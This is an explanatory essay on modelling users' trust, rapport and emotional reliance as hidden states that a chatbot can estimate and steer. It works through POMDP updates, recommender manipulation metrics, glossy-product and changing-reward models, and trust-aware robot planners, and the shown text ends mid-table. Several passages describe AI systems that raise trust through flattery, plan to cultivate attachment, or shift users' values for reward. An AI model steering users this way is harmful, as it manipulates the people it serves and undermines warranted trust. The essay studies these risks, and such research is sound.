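# Rapport and Trust as User States That a Conversational AI Can Steer

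## Trust, rapport and emotional reliance as hidden states

Trust, rapport and emotional reliance are conditions that a person can develop toward a conversational AI system such as ChatGPT, over one long conversation or months of short ones. Each is a user state, meaning a condition that persists between turns and affects what the user does next. Engineers call it a hidden or latent state because a system cannot observe it directly and has to infer it from behaviour. The system's replies can also change it. Steering a user state means choosing outputs, by design or through training, that move it in a given direction.

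### One user, thirty evenings

The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a study in which OpenAI and MIT recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month.

In the first week, Ana asks the assistant about her rental contract, checks its answers against a tenants' website and finds them right. Her trust rises, and she stops checking. In the second week, the assistant gets a notice period wrong, which nearly costs her a month's rent, and she goes back to checking. But they now have running jokes, she no longer has to explain who her colleagues are, and she enjoys their evening conversations more than before, so rapport rises while trust falls. By the fourth week, the jokes no longer amuse her and she finds the conversations dull. Her rapport has fallen, but her emotional reliance has grown, as she still opens the app first after a bad day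 and feels low when she closes it. Then an update makes the assistant more accurate but rather curt, so her trust rises and she likes it less.

Trust here means the user's expectation that the system will serve their goals when they are uncertain and could be harmed. This definition is almost unchanged from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of why people use or refuse automated machinery. It treats trust as an attitude, separate from what people then do. Ana may trust the assistant's reading of her contract and still ring a lawyer, because she could lose the flat if the reading is wrong. *Trust Us*, which compares the field's two most cited definitions, describes people as weighing their trust against the perceived risk to form an intention to depend on the system or not. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) takes the stricter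 view that there is no trust at all unless the user perceives a risk. If this is right, a survey that asks people whether they trust a chatbot with a trivial task measures something other than trust.

Rapport is the felt closeness, liking and ease between user and system. *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990) divides rapport between people into mutual attentiveness, positivity (friendliness and warmth) and coordination (the sense of being in sync). It proposes that positivity matters more between strangers, and coordination more between people who know each other. If so, a questionnaire about warmth would track Ana's rapport better on day two than on day thirty.

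They also held that rapport exists only in interaction, which sits awkwardly with calling it a state of the user. What Ana carries from one evening to the next, though, is her feeling of rapport, and Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal allow that one party can produce that feeling in another by displaying an interest and warmth that are not there. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, take the same line on AI: the user's perception makes the relationship significant, and whether the system reciprocates is largely irrelevant. (Socioaffective alignment is their term for aligning a system with a user's goals while accounting for how the two change each other socially and emotionally.)

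Emotional reliance is turning to the system for comfort or company and missing it when it is absent. It is narrower than the "reliance" of Lee and See, who mean any case of leaving a machine to do its job. The four-week trial in MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* treated emotional dependence on the chatbot as a separate outcome from loneliness and time with other people. Ana's fourth week resembles a result in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), which reports a month-long experiment in which researchers used a steering vector to raise or lower an assistant's relationship-seeking. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken a trait. Users' sadness at the end of conversations grew week by week even as the quality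 of the relationship declined.

*DialToM* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models reason about speakers' mental states, does not keep the three apart. It adds trust to the usual list of beliefs, desires and intentions, then combines ability, benevolence and integrity into a single measure of "active interpersonal rapport strength". Ana's second week would barely change her score on such a scale, because the fall in trust and the rise in rapport partly cancel.

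### What the word "state" commits one to

Calling Ana's trust a state is a stronger claim than saying she trusts the assistant. It implies four things, each of which could be false: her trust persists between turns, it summarises everything in her history that matters for what comes next, it predicts her behaviour, and the assistant's actions change it.

Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, offer some evidence on whether these states persist between sessions. They had 24 students talk to a voice agent with memory for about five minutes a day over ten sessions. After each session, the students rated familiarity, comfort with self-disclosure, how well the agent seemed to remember them, conversation quality and enjoyment. The best predictor of a session's ratings was often the previous session's ratings. This may partly reflect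 that some people rate everything high, so the main regressions compare each student's ratings with that same student's ratings over time. In those regressions, conversation quality had the strongest tie to enjoyment on the same day but predicted none of the other ratings a day later. One extra point of perceived memory on the seven-point scale, however, went with about 0.17 points more comfort with self-disclosure at the next session. Only self-disclosure rose steadily across the ten days.

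A good conversation looks more like an event than a state, and no single "relationship" variable would fit all five ratings. The study had only 24 participants, so failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none.

The demand that a state summarise history is the boldest of the four. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, call trust "a compact approximation of the interaction history". In symbols, if h is everything that has happened so far and θ is the current level of trust, they assume

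P(user's action | situation, θ) = P(user's action | situation, h).

Once θ is known, the rest of the past adds no information. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) compresses the past further, to a weighted tally of good and bad experiences, which ignores their order. If Ana's trust on day thirty depends on whether the wrong notice period came on the first evening or in the second week, two users with the same tally but different histories will behave differently, and the state needs another variable.

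To predict behaviour from the hidden state, a modeller also needs a trust-behaviour model, which is an assumption about how a person acts at each level of trust. If Ana's trust is low, she might ignore the assistant and use her own judgement, or she might do the opposite of what it recommends.

An agent's actions can change the user's state, as one of Sumida's participants described in an interview. The agent forgot the name of the participant's cat and asked the same questions again. From then on, the participant treated the sessions as speaking practice and gave up on building a relationship.

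### The POMDP, with one update worked through

The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the standard mathematical framework for acting on something one cannot see. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) states that human internal states such as trust can serve as its hidden states. In Ana's case, the POMDP has the following parts.

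- The states, S: her trust is high or low. (A real model would have more levels.)
- The actions, A: the replies the assistant can give.
- The observations: what the assistant can see, here whether she follows its advice or ignores it.
- The transition function, T(s, a, s′): the probability that action a takes her from state s to state s′.
- The observation function, O(o, a, s′): the probability of seeing o once she is in s′.
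- The reward, R(s, a), which a designer chooses, and a discount factor γ, below 1, that makes later reward count for less.

The assistant never learns the state for certain. It keeps a belief b, a probability for each state, and a policy maps beliefs to actions. After every turn it revises the belief by Bayes' rule, which *Learning to Trust* (2025) gives in compact form:

b′(s′) = η · O(o, a, s′) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

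The sum runs over the states Ana might have been in before, and η rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the assistant starts with a 0.50 probability that Ana's trust is high, then gives her advice and explains its reasons. The explanation has a 0.2 probability of raising low trust to high, and high trust has a 0.9 probability of staying high. Before she reacts, the probability of high trust is therefore 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.55. Suppose also that she ignores advice 20% of the time when her trust is high and 70% of the time when it is low. If she ignores this advice, the probability of high trust falls to (0.2 × 0.55) / (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.45) = 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.315), or about 0.26. If she follows it, the probability rises to 0.44 / 0.575, or about 0.77.

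In that calculation, the rise from 0.50 to 0.55 represents a change that the advice caused in Ana. The drop from 0.55 to 0.26 reflects only a change in what the assistant has grounds to believe about her.

All the numbers are invented, and developers of a working system would have to estimate them from data. The observation function is harder to estimate because people can leave a machine unused even when they trust it. Lee and See list several reasons, including lack of time, workload and confidence in their own skill. If Ana skipped the advice because her train was arriving, a model without a variable for haste would wrongly count that as distrust.

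### Estimating, planning and moving

Work on user states often runs together three activities that can occur separately.

A system can estimate a user's state without choosing what to say next, as in two tasks from 2026. *Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI* (2026) uses text, sound and video to predict rapport in conversations between people and robots outside the laboratory. The ratings it predicts come from third-party observers, so they reflect how much rapport an outsider sees, which may differ from what the user feels. In *The 2026 ACII Dyadic Conversations (DaiKon) Workshop & Challenge* (2026), entrants' systems output a rapport value for each successive window of a conversation.

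A system can plan over a state by choosing actions for their expected effect on it and on the reward that depends on it. Just after Ana ignored the first piece of advice, the belief was 0.26. The assistant now has a second piece of advice, worth 10 units of reward if she follows it. If it offers this advice at once, the same arithmetic gives a 49% chance that she follows it, for an expected reward of 4.9. It could instead use a turn to give her a small tip that she can check on the spot and that turns low trust into high with probability 0.6. The chance that she then follows the second piece of advice is 64%, for an expected reward of 6.1 after applying a discount factor of 0.95 for the delay. The planner therefore gives the tip first, solely for its effect on her trust.

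*Aura* (2026) estimates how likely a learner is to be in each emotional state, such as frustration or boredom, and picks interventions by their long-run value. Its developers lacked long-term records of real learners, so they fitted the model's probabilities to 24,929 sessions that GPT-4o wrote. Its estimates of what helps a bored student may therefore largely reflect how GPT-4o portrays students.

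A POMDP model of a conversation need not include a user state that the system can steer. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) treats the user's goal as the hidden part of the state, the system's replies as actions and the user's next message as the observation. In this formulation the goal cannot change during the conversation, so the system can learn and serve the goal but cannot shift it.

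Finally, a system can change a user's state without representing it. In *Rapport-Driven Virtual Agent*, Baihagi, García Contreras and colleagues (2024) prompted a language model to follow a rapport-building strategy in small talk with people it was meeting for the first time. Such a prompt can work without any running estimate of how close the user feels. Training on user approval could have the same result. If people approve more of replies that raise their trust or liking, training favours those replies, whether or not anything inside the model represents trust. An auditor who searched such a system for a trust variable might find nothing, and would have to look for evidence in users by comparing their trust or behaviour with a baseline.

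### Shortcuts, flattery and warranted trust

Ana cannot check every answer. Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits of attention, memory and time, using mental shortcuts such as trust. Lee and See describe trust as a "social decision heuristic" that guides people when fully understanding the machine is impractical. This is a problem for any definition of manipulation based on the limits of human reasoning. If influence through a shortcut were enough to count as manipulation, an assistant that earned Ana's trust by being right for a month would come close to manipulating her.

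Sycophancy is a more obvious possible cause. It means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user more than the facts support. Kirk and colleagues point out that experiments some thirty years ago found that users prefer computers that flatter and praise them. Flattery can therefore raise liking, and perhaps trust, without any change in reliability.

Warranted trust has to match how reliable the system is. Lee and See call this match calibration, and use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do. Jacovi and colleagues add that the system's reliability must also be the cause of the trust. In their example, a well-funded developer builds both an accurate model and a polished interface, and the user trusts the model because of the interface. The level of trust may be right, but the trust is still unwarranted because it would stay the same if the model got worse. They propose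 testing for this by measuring trust, secretly improving or handicapping the system, and measuring trust again. The more the trust moves with reliability, the more of it was warranted. For Ana, the test would mean making the contract advice worse while leaving the jokes unchanged.

### Two questions, and why memory matters

Can researchers model trust, rapport and emotional reliance as hidden states that a system estimates and changes, in a way that holds up with real users? When a system does change these states, is that manipulation under definitions based on bounded rationality?

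Memory across sessions makes both questions more pressing. Kirk and colleagues observed in 2025 that most conversations with AI still started anew each time, without the continuity that makes a series of interactions feel like a relationship. Ana's own trust persisted overnight, but without memory, the assistant's belief about it went back to 0.50 every evening. An assistant that remembers can start each day with what it inferred the day before, and can choose a reply tonight for what it will make possible next week. Memory can make sessions feel connected even without such planning. Sumida's agent opened each session by bringing up something from the last one, and one participant said that hearing their own name was enough to make the talk feel like a continuation of the day before.

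Platformer reported an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, 1.2 million people at the time, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, the company has responded by training its model to discourage exclusive attachment. This training is also a way of steering emotional reliance, in this case downward.

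## Formal tests of manipulation from recommender systems and online platforms

An assistant can raise Ana's trust by being right about her rental contract or by flattering her. In a POMDP, both actions could have the same transition probabilities, which would leave a planner no basis for choosing between them. A researcher needs a further test to call one of them manipulation.

Researchers who study recommender systems, the software that chooses which video, song or product to show next, have defined formal tests of manipulation. Recommenders change users' preferences while satisfying those preferences, and platforms earn money from clicks regardless of what caused them. The tests concern clicks and purchases, so they need some adapting before they apply to trust or rapport.

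### Mirror's before and after

When clicks go up, a recommender may have learned what people like or how to make them click on things they like less. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) presents Mirror, a simulation framework for distinguishing the two.

They start from bounded rationality. In one of their simulations, a traveller chooses between a fast, expensive option and a slow, cheap one, and slightly prefers the fast one. A third option, slower and more expensive than the cheap one, makes the cheap one look good by comparison, which is called the decoy effect. When the recommender put the cheap option and its decoy at the top of the list, total clicks rose, but a smaller share of them went to the fast option the traveller preferred. A platform that tracked only its click-through rate (the share of displayed items that users click) would have recorded an improvement.

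Mirror assumes that a user's observed behaviour truly reflects the user's preferences at that moment. It also assumes that a recommender has manipulated a user's preferences if they change during the interaction, compared with before it, and the change brings the platform more revenue, for instance through clicks or purchases. This definition does not require intent, because Zhu and colleagues argue that the harm to the user is the same with or without it.

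An evaluation then has four stages.

1. Simulated users look at every item on its own, before they have received any recommendations. The probability that a user clicks on an item shown alone is the user's initial preference score for it. The items with the highest scores are the user's favourites.
2. The researchers collect training data by letting simple strategies recommend items to these users. One strategy ranks items by initial preference, another goes all out for clicks, and the researchers mix the resulting data in different proportions.
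3. They train a recommendation algorithm on the mixture and let it interact with the same users.
4. They compute the metrics.

Showing items one at a time in the first stage removes the influence of neighbouring items and of earlier recommendations. Mirror covers only these two channels of manipulation.

The main metric, the Manipulation Score, compares a ranked list with an "unbiased ranking" of the same items, which orders them by how likely the user is to click on each, given the user's initial preferences. The baseline is therefore another arrangement of the same list and not an earlier date. Write C for the click rate and F for the share of clicks that go to favourites, with the subscript D for the list under test and U for the unbiased ranking. Then

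Manipulation Score = exp( max{(F_U − F_D) / (F_U + F_D), 0} + max{(C_D − C_U) / (C_U + C_D), 0} )

Suppose a new ordering raises the click rate from 0.20 to 0.30 and lowers the favourite share from 0.60 to 0.40. The favourites term is 0.20 / 1.00 = 0.2, the clicks term is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2, and the score is exp(0.4), or about 1.49. A score of 1 means no manipulation, and the upper limit is e², about 7.4. The score goes up when clicks rise and when the favourite share falls. (The paper has one sentence that gives these two correlations the other way round, but the formula is unambiguous.)

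The formula is looser than the definition it is supposed to measure. The second assumption requires both a change in preferences and a gain to the platform, but the formula adds two terms, and either alone can push the score above 1. If clicks rise from 0.20 to 0.30 and the favourite share rises from 0.60 to 0.70, the score is exp(0.2), or 1.22, even though the user clicks more and gets more of what they originally wanted.

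For change over time there is a second metric, Preference Shift. After r rounds of recommendations, the researchers again show each item alone, to the user as they now are, and compare the new ranking of favourites, L_r, with the original one, L₀:

PS_r = 1 − (1 − p) · Σ_d p^(d−1) · (overlap of the top d items in L₀ and L_r) / d

The sum runs over depths d = 1, 2, 3, …, and p, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the top of the list gets. The shift ranges from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for rankings with nothing in common. If a user's first and second favourites swap places and nothing else changes, the shift is 1 − p, which is 0.5 when p = 0.5. With the same p, swapping second and third place instead gives a shift of 0.125.

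### What the simulated users did

Zhu and colleagues ran one experiment on 35,000 queries from a search engine's logs, using a neural network trained to imitate the logged clicks to simulate users. The unbiased ranking had a click rate of 0.196, with 84% of clicks on favourites. A "greedy" strategy that tried every ordering and chose the one with the most clicks had a click rate of 0.232, but only 55% of those clicks were on favourites, for a score of 1.38. The items were the same, so reordering alone increased clicks by about 18%.

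The trained algorithms' scores fell in between and were close together. DeepFM, which rates each item separately, scored 1.12. SetRank, which considers the whole list at once, scored 1.14 and had the highest click rate of the trained algorithms. LambdaFM had the worst score among them, 1.15, even though it got fewer clicks than SetRank. This is to be expected, because the formula adds the user's loss to the platform's gain without requiring both.

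The training data mattered a lot. As the researchers increased the proportion of greedy data, all of the algorithms moved towards more clicks and fewer favourites. An algorithm that only fits past behaviour can therefore inherit manipulation from the system that produced its training data.

Another simulation is closer to a long relationship with an assistant. Users received up to 20 recommendations from ten topics of differing quality. Good items used less of a user's time budget, so users who received them stayed longer. One strategy kept to each user's initial interests, while a planning strategy estimated how many clicks a topic would bring over the remaining rounds. The planning strategy had the lower click rate for the first nine rounds and the higher one from the tenth. It ended with a Preference Shift of 0.0203 and a favourite share of 28%, compared with 0.0024 and 67% for the strategy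 that kept to initial interests.

The planner got its clicks by moving users from topics they liked towards topics of higher quality, much as a good librarian does, so its behaviour was less bad than these figures make it look. The simulation does show that a system can accept fewer clicks now in order to change a user and get more later. The POMDP planner behaved similarly when it gave Ana an easy tip first. But the metrics do not distinguish whether the change is good or bad for the user.

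The last experiment used a model of players fitted to logs from a games company. Preference Shift was 0.774 under a strategy trained purely for clicks and 0.650 under the one that always followed initial preferences, so most of the measured shift occurred even with the recommender that was meant to be harmless. Only the difference, 0.124, reflects what the strategy trained for clicks added, and Zhu and colleagues subtract the lower value in one of their plots. Anyone who applied Preference Shift to a chatbot without such a comparison would attribute changes to the chatbot that would have happened anyway.

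No people took part in any of this work. The "real users" that the paper concludes can be manipulated are models fitted to real users' clicks. These models may overstate or fail to capture how a list's order influences a person.

### Where the bounded rationality went

Bounded rationality is the reason for building Mirror, but the definition of manipulation leaves it out and requires only that preferences changed and the platform gained. Suppose a music service plays a user some opera, and the user grows to love it and renews their subscription because of it. This counts as manipulation under the definition, even though nobody exploited a limit of the user's attention, memory or reasoning.

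The first assumption, that behaviour always reflects what the user prefers at that moment, makes the problem worse because it rules out mistaken clicks. Under this assumption, the traveller who falls for the decoy now prefers the slow option. This is convenient for a researcher who has only click logs, but it removes the gap between what people want and what they do, and that gap was the reason to worry about bounded rationality.

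Mirror can also miss exploitation. A headline that promises more than the article delivers may be very tempting even when it is the only thing on the screen. It would then have a high initial preference score, and a recommender that served it all day would appear to respect the user's wishes. The framework detects tricks that depend on order and history, but it misses items that are deceptive in themselves because the baseline already includes their appeal.

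### Glossy products and unsuspecting users

A definition of manipulation based on bounded rationality has to specify which limit the platform exploits. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023), a working paper hosted by the Brookings Institution, includes only one such limit. Users don't realize how much better the platform has become at predicting them, but they are otherwise ideal reasoners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

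In the model, a platform offers a user one of several products at a time, at a price it chooses. Each product has either high quality, worth 1 to the user, or low quality, worth 0. A user who buys a low-quality product will eventually get bad news about it, but some low-quality products are "glossy" at first, and while the gloss lasts no bad news arrives. Gloss might be attractive packaging or a cost that only shows up later. Three rates or probabilities do most of the work:

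- λ is the probability that a low-quality product starts out glossy.
- ρ is the rate at which gloss wears off.
- γ is the rate at which bad news arrives once it has.

Users know that gloss exists and how common it is, but they cannot see which products have it. Before AI, the platform cannot see this either. It offers whichever product the user thinks is most likely to be good, and moves on to the next when bad news about that product arrives. With AI, the platform can work out from the behaviour of similar users which products start out glossy for this user. The user does not realise this, and so draws no conclusions from what the platform offers.

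A platform that can tell which products are glossy can choose whether the user gains or loses on average. When λ = 0.5 and the user thinks a product has a 0.5 probability of being good, the platform charges 0.5, the most the user will pay. If the product is glossy, it is certainly bad, and the user loses 1/2 for every unit of time they keep buying it. If it is not glossy, the probability that it is good rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3, and the user gains 1/6 on average. One product in four is glossy, so if the platform cannot tell which ones are, the user's expected gains and losses cancel: 3/4 × 1/6 − 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.

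The platform chooses according to how long the gloss lasts. If gloss wears off quickly, a glossy product soon disappoints, the user stops paying for it, and the platform does better by steering them to something else. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the helpfulness effect. If gloss lasts, the glossy product is the safer source of income because no bad news will interrupt sales, which they call the manipulation effect. The user even comes to think better of the product, because a bad product without gloss would probably have produced bad news by now. In the example, if the gloss never wore off, the user's belief and the price would climb from 0.50 towards 0.67 while the product remained worthless.

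They prove that the platform's extra knowledge makes users better off on average when ρ is large enough and worse off when ρ is small enough. The platform's profits rise either way. The theorems don't cover values of ρ in between. When gloss lasts and users have little idea which products are good, having more products hurts them further, since the platform has more glossy ones to choose from. These three results also appear in the journal version, *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025).

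The harm depends on the one thing users fail to account for, which is the platform's knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues note in a footnote that users who did account for it could take any offer other than the most promising product as a sign of manipulation, and the platform would then be unable to use what it knows. Telling users about the platform's knowledge might therefore protect them, though Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that it would change behaviour much.

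Unlike Mirror, this model handles the librarian case correctly. Under this model, steering a user to a better product is helpful, even though it changes beliefs and makes money, because each product has a true quality that determines whether the user gained. The model depends on this fixed standard and cannot account for a user whose idea of a good product changes along the way.

### When the system changes what the user values

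Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, take up that case. They extend the standard model of sequential decisions, in which a single reward function scores every outcome, into what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S and A are the sets of states and actions, as before. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in, where a cognitive state θ covers anything that affects how they judge outcomes, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, so the same person can score the same outcome differently at different times. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′, so an action can change the outside world, the person, or both.

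The following example and its numbers are invented. Late each afternoon, Ana's assistant either stays quiet or invites her to talk. If it stays quiet, she spends the evening with friends and is not attached to the assistant the next day. If it invites her to talk, she stays in and chats, and the next day she is attached to it, which changes how she ranks the two kinds of evening.

| | Evening with friends | Evening of chat |
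|---|---|---|
| Ana when unattached | 6 | 2 |
| Ana when attached | 3 | 9 |

Suppose Ana is unattached at the start of three evenings. By her initial values, the assistant staying quiet every time is worth 18 and inviting her to chat every time is worth 6. By the values she would have once attached, staying quiet is worth 9 and inviting her is worth 27. No behaviour by the assistant is best by both sets of values, which Carroll and colleagues call a normatively ambiguous situation.

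Letting Ana judge each evening by her preferences on that evening can still reward the assistant for changing them. Over three evenings, staying quiet gives 6 + 6 + 6 = 18, and inviting her gives 2 + 9 + 9 = 20. Under this rule the assistant should invite her, because one evening she does not much enjoy makes her enjoy the next two more. Over only two evenings, staying quiet gives 12 and inviting her gives 11, so the assistant should leave her alone. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with a system that can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the idea beforehand and is delighted afterwards, so a system that plans far enough ahead always does it.

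The paper compares eight objectives that a designer might give such a system, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts. The table applies each objective to Ana's three evenings, once with her unattached at the start and once with her already attached, and lists the main weakness the paper identifies in it.

| Objective | Who judges each evening | Ana starts unattached | Ana starts attached | Main weakness |
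|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ana as she is that evening | Chat every time | Chat every time | Often rewards influence |
| Final reward | Ana as she is at the end | Chat every time | Chat every time | Earlier selves have no say, so influence has free rein |
| Initial reward | Ana as she was at the start | Friends every time | Chat every time | Locks in the starting values |
| Natural shifts reward | Ana as she would have been had the assistant stayed quiet | Friends every time | Chat once, then friends | Gives up on helping people improve on where they would have drifted |
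| Constrained real-time reward | Ana that evening, but the assistant may not alter how her values develop | Friends every time | Friends every time | May allow little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | Ana that evening, with no thought for later ones | Friends every time | Chat every time | Less capable, and still allows influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | The version of Ana that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer | The designer must decide which values are right |
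| ParetoUD | Every version of Ana, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | Friends every time | Friends every time | Inaction may be the only option left |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either allow undesirable influence in some settings or are too cautious to be practical. The safest is ParetoUD, one of their own proposals. It permits an assistant to influence Ana only if every version of her would judge the result at least as good as if the assistant had done nothing. Among the permitted behaviours, it selects one that cannot be improved on for one version of her without making another worse off. In Ana's case, the assistant can only stay silent. An assistant that taught her to cook might pass the test if attached and unattached Ana both liked the results.

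Judging an AI by the user's original values protects the user only weakly against influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. Becoming a poet changes him, and he dislikes the life and is miserable, but the AI keeps encouraging him because only his original values count.

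How far ahead the system plans also matters, but not in a consistent direction. A system with a short horizon has no incentive to influence people slowly, because it would lose reward at first and gain only beyond its horizon. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for cases where the person can change only once and cannot change back. If the system can get more reward per step in the long run after the change than without it, then a system that plans far enough ahead, and lets the person judge each moment as it comes, will cause the change. But a system with a short horizon will serve clickbait, because it gets the clicks now and ignores the later loss of the user's trust. Planning ahead therefore gives an assistant reason both to look after Ana's trust and to cultivate her attachment.

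Suppose the assistant in Ana's example invites her to a choir instead of a chat, with every number unchanged. Before she tries it she would rather see her friends, but after one evening she loves it. Few people would call that invitation manipulation. Carroll and colleagues observe that changing the story in this way, without changing the mathematics, can make an influence seem desirable or objectionable. If so, no test that looks only at states, actions and rewards will always identify manipulation correctly. The missing information may be how Ana's preferences changed, for instance whether she could see the change coming or would have agreed to it. Philosophical definitions of manipulation deal with such matters directly.

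All of this assumes that the system knows Ana's values and exactly how they will change. Carroll and colleagues point out that real systems would have to learn both, but argue that the assumption strengthens their case because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. Even if a chatbot could measure Ana's trust and attachment without error, its designer would still have to decide whether it should serve her values as they are before or after they change.

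### From clicks to conversation

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, offer a common notation that helps to carry these ideas over to dialogue. A user has an internal state x, receives an input u from the system and produces an observable output y. Two equations link them, with w standing for outside disturbances:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t) and y_t = g(x_t, u_t, w_t)

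The first describes how the system changes the user, and the second describes how the user's state affects behaviour. In their example, x is a viewer's attention span, u is the quality of a video and y is the time spent watching. At each step, attention span halves and then rises by the quality of the video. Watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. For a chatbot, x could be trust, rapport or emotional reliance, u a reply, and y the length of a session or whether Ana follows the advice.

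A test of manipulation needs two more things, namely a baseline and a measure of what the system gains.

| Test | User state | Baseline | System's action | Gain to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation Score | What Ana wants from tonight's conversation | The same material, in the order her initial preferences favour | Choosing what to bring up first | More or longer conversations |
| Preference Shift | How she ranks topics, or ways to spend an evening | Her ranking before the first session | All the replies so far | Not part of the formula |
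| Behavioural manipulation | Her belief that the assistant is good | The same assistant without knowledge of what hides its faults from her | Choosing a style or an answer | Subscription fees, time, personal data |
| Dynamic-reward process | What she values, including any attachment | How her values would have developed had the assistant done nothing | Each reply | Whatever the designer rewards |

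Some of these methods are easier to apply to a conversational AI than others. Mirror's first stage requires every item to be judged alone and in advance, which is possible with a list of songs but not with replies the assistant hasn't written yet. A developer could instead ask Ana in her first week to rank several ways of spending an evening, and ask again a month later. If chat and friends had traded first and second place, her Preference Shift would be 0.5 with p = 0.5. The same swap between jazz and opera would also give 0.5. The developer would also need a comparison group of similar users, because Ana can't repeat the month with a different assistant.

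The model of glossy products fits conversation rather well. A confident, friendly manner can act as gloss on a wrong answer, much as the polished interface did in the example from Jacovi and colleagues. The model's "bad news" corresponds to Ana's discovery that the answer was wrong. She discovered the error about her notice period within days, so gloss on that sort of answer would do the assistant little good. Advice about whether to forgive her sister, however, may never get a clear test. If the model is right, an assistant that knew which manner disarmed Ana would do the most harm with this kind of advice, because the gloss lasts longer. The assistant could also choose from far more "products" than a shop could stock, since it can deliver any answer in countless styles.

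The system's gain is the part of these tests that carries over least certainly to chatbots. On a shopping platform, the price is money that one side pays the other. A chatbot company might earn more from long conversations, or might lose money on them if it charges a flat monthly fee. The model's own objective comes from its training, and a model trained on user approval has a different objective from the company's. A test that requires the platform to benefit could therefore give different results for the company and the model.

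### Choosing a baseline

The first difficulty arises with new users. Mirror treats the preferences a user has before meeting the system as the standard, and counts any profitable departure from them as manipulation. A person who has listened to music for twenty years may well have preferences that deserve to be the standard. But a new user's trust in an assistant is largely uninformed, because it rests on advertisements, films and what friends have told them, and moving away from it may be an improvement.

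Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assistant answers 90% of questions about rental contracts correctly. Ana at first expects it to be right 50% of the time, and after a month of checking its answers she expects 88%. Another user, Ben, starts at 90% by luck, and after a month of the assistant's jokes and compliments he expects 99%. Both now use the assistant more. If "preferences" is read to include trust, then under Mirror's second assumption both users were manipulated, and Ana more so, because her estimate moved 38 points and Ben's moved 9. But Ana's error fell from 40 points to 2, while Ben's rose from 0 to 9.

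For trust, the obvious fix is to measure distance from the assistant's actual reliability instead of from the user's starting point. This is the standard of warranted trust, and its role is similar to that of true quality for Acemoglu and colleagues. It works well for contract questions, which have right answers. It works less well when Ana trusts the assistant with something broader, because her own goals may have changed. If she were not attached to the assistant, she would consider it reliable if it reminded her of dinner with her friends, but once attached she might mean that it is always there at eleven at night. The assistant's reliability then depends on whether her standard is the one she held before or after becoming attached, so the problem that Carroll and colleagues describe returns.

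Carroll and colleagues' own baseline is what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This improves on comparing users with their starting point, because it accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the large shift that the games simulation showed even under its harmless strategy. But it is not obvious what doing nothing means for a chatbot. If Ana asks a question and gets no answer, that will affect her trust too. One could compare her with an Ana who never installed the app and used the tenants' website, one who had a plain, businesslike assistant, or one who still had last month's version. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction is hard to define in practice, and advise more caution when it is.

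The measured effect on rapport depends heavily on which comparison is chosen. In an example that borrows Dean and colleagues' equation for attention span, Ana's rapport halves between sessions and then rises by the warmth of the assistant's replies. With a constant warmth of 1, her rapport goes from 0 to 1, then to 1.5 and 1.75, and levels off at 2. A businesslike assistant with a warmth of 0.5 would have brought her to 1, and no assistant would have left her at 0. If last month's version had a warmth of 1.5, it would have brought her to 3. So the same assistant has raised her rapport by 2, raised it by 1 or lowered it by 1, depending on the comparison. A researcher can check the assistant's answers to see whether a rise in trust in its contract advice was justified, but there is no similar check for rapport, because no fact about the assistant determines how close Ana ought to feel to it.

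## Robots that plan around human trust

People can often see easily whether a robot deserves trust, because a robot arm either puts a glass on the tray or drops it. Roboticists have built planners that choose actions partly for their effect on human trust, and have tested some of these planners with people.

### Clearing a table

Chen and colleagues had a robot arm and a person clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reached for one object at a time, and the person either let it continue or picked up the object instead. If the person stepped in, the team earned nothing. Otherwise, the reward depended on how the robot did.

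| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |

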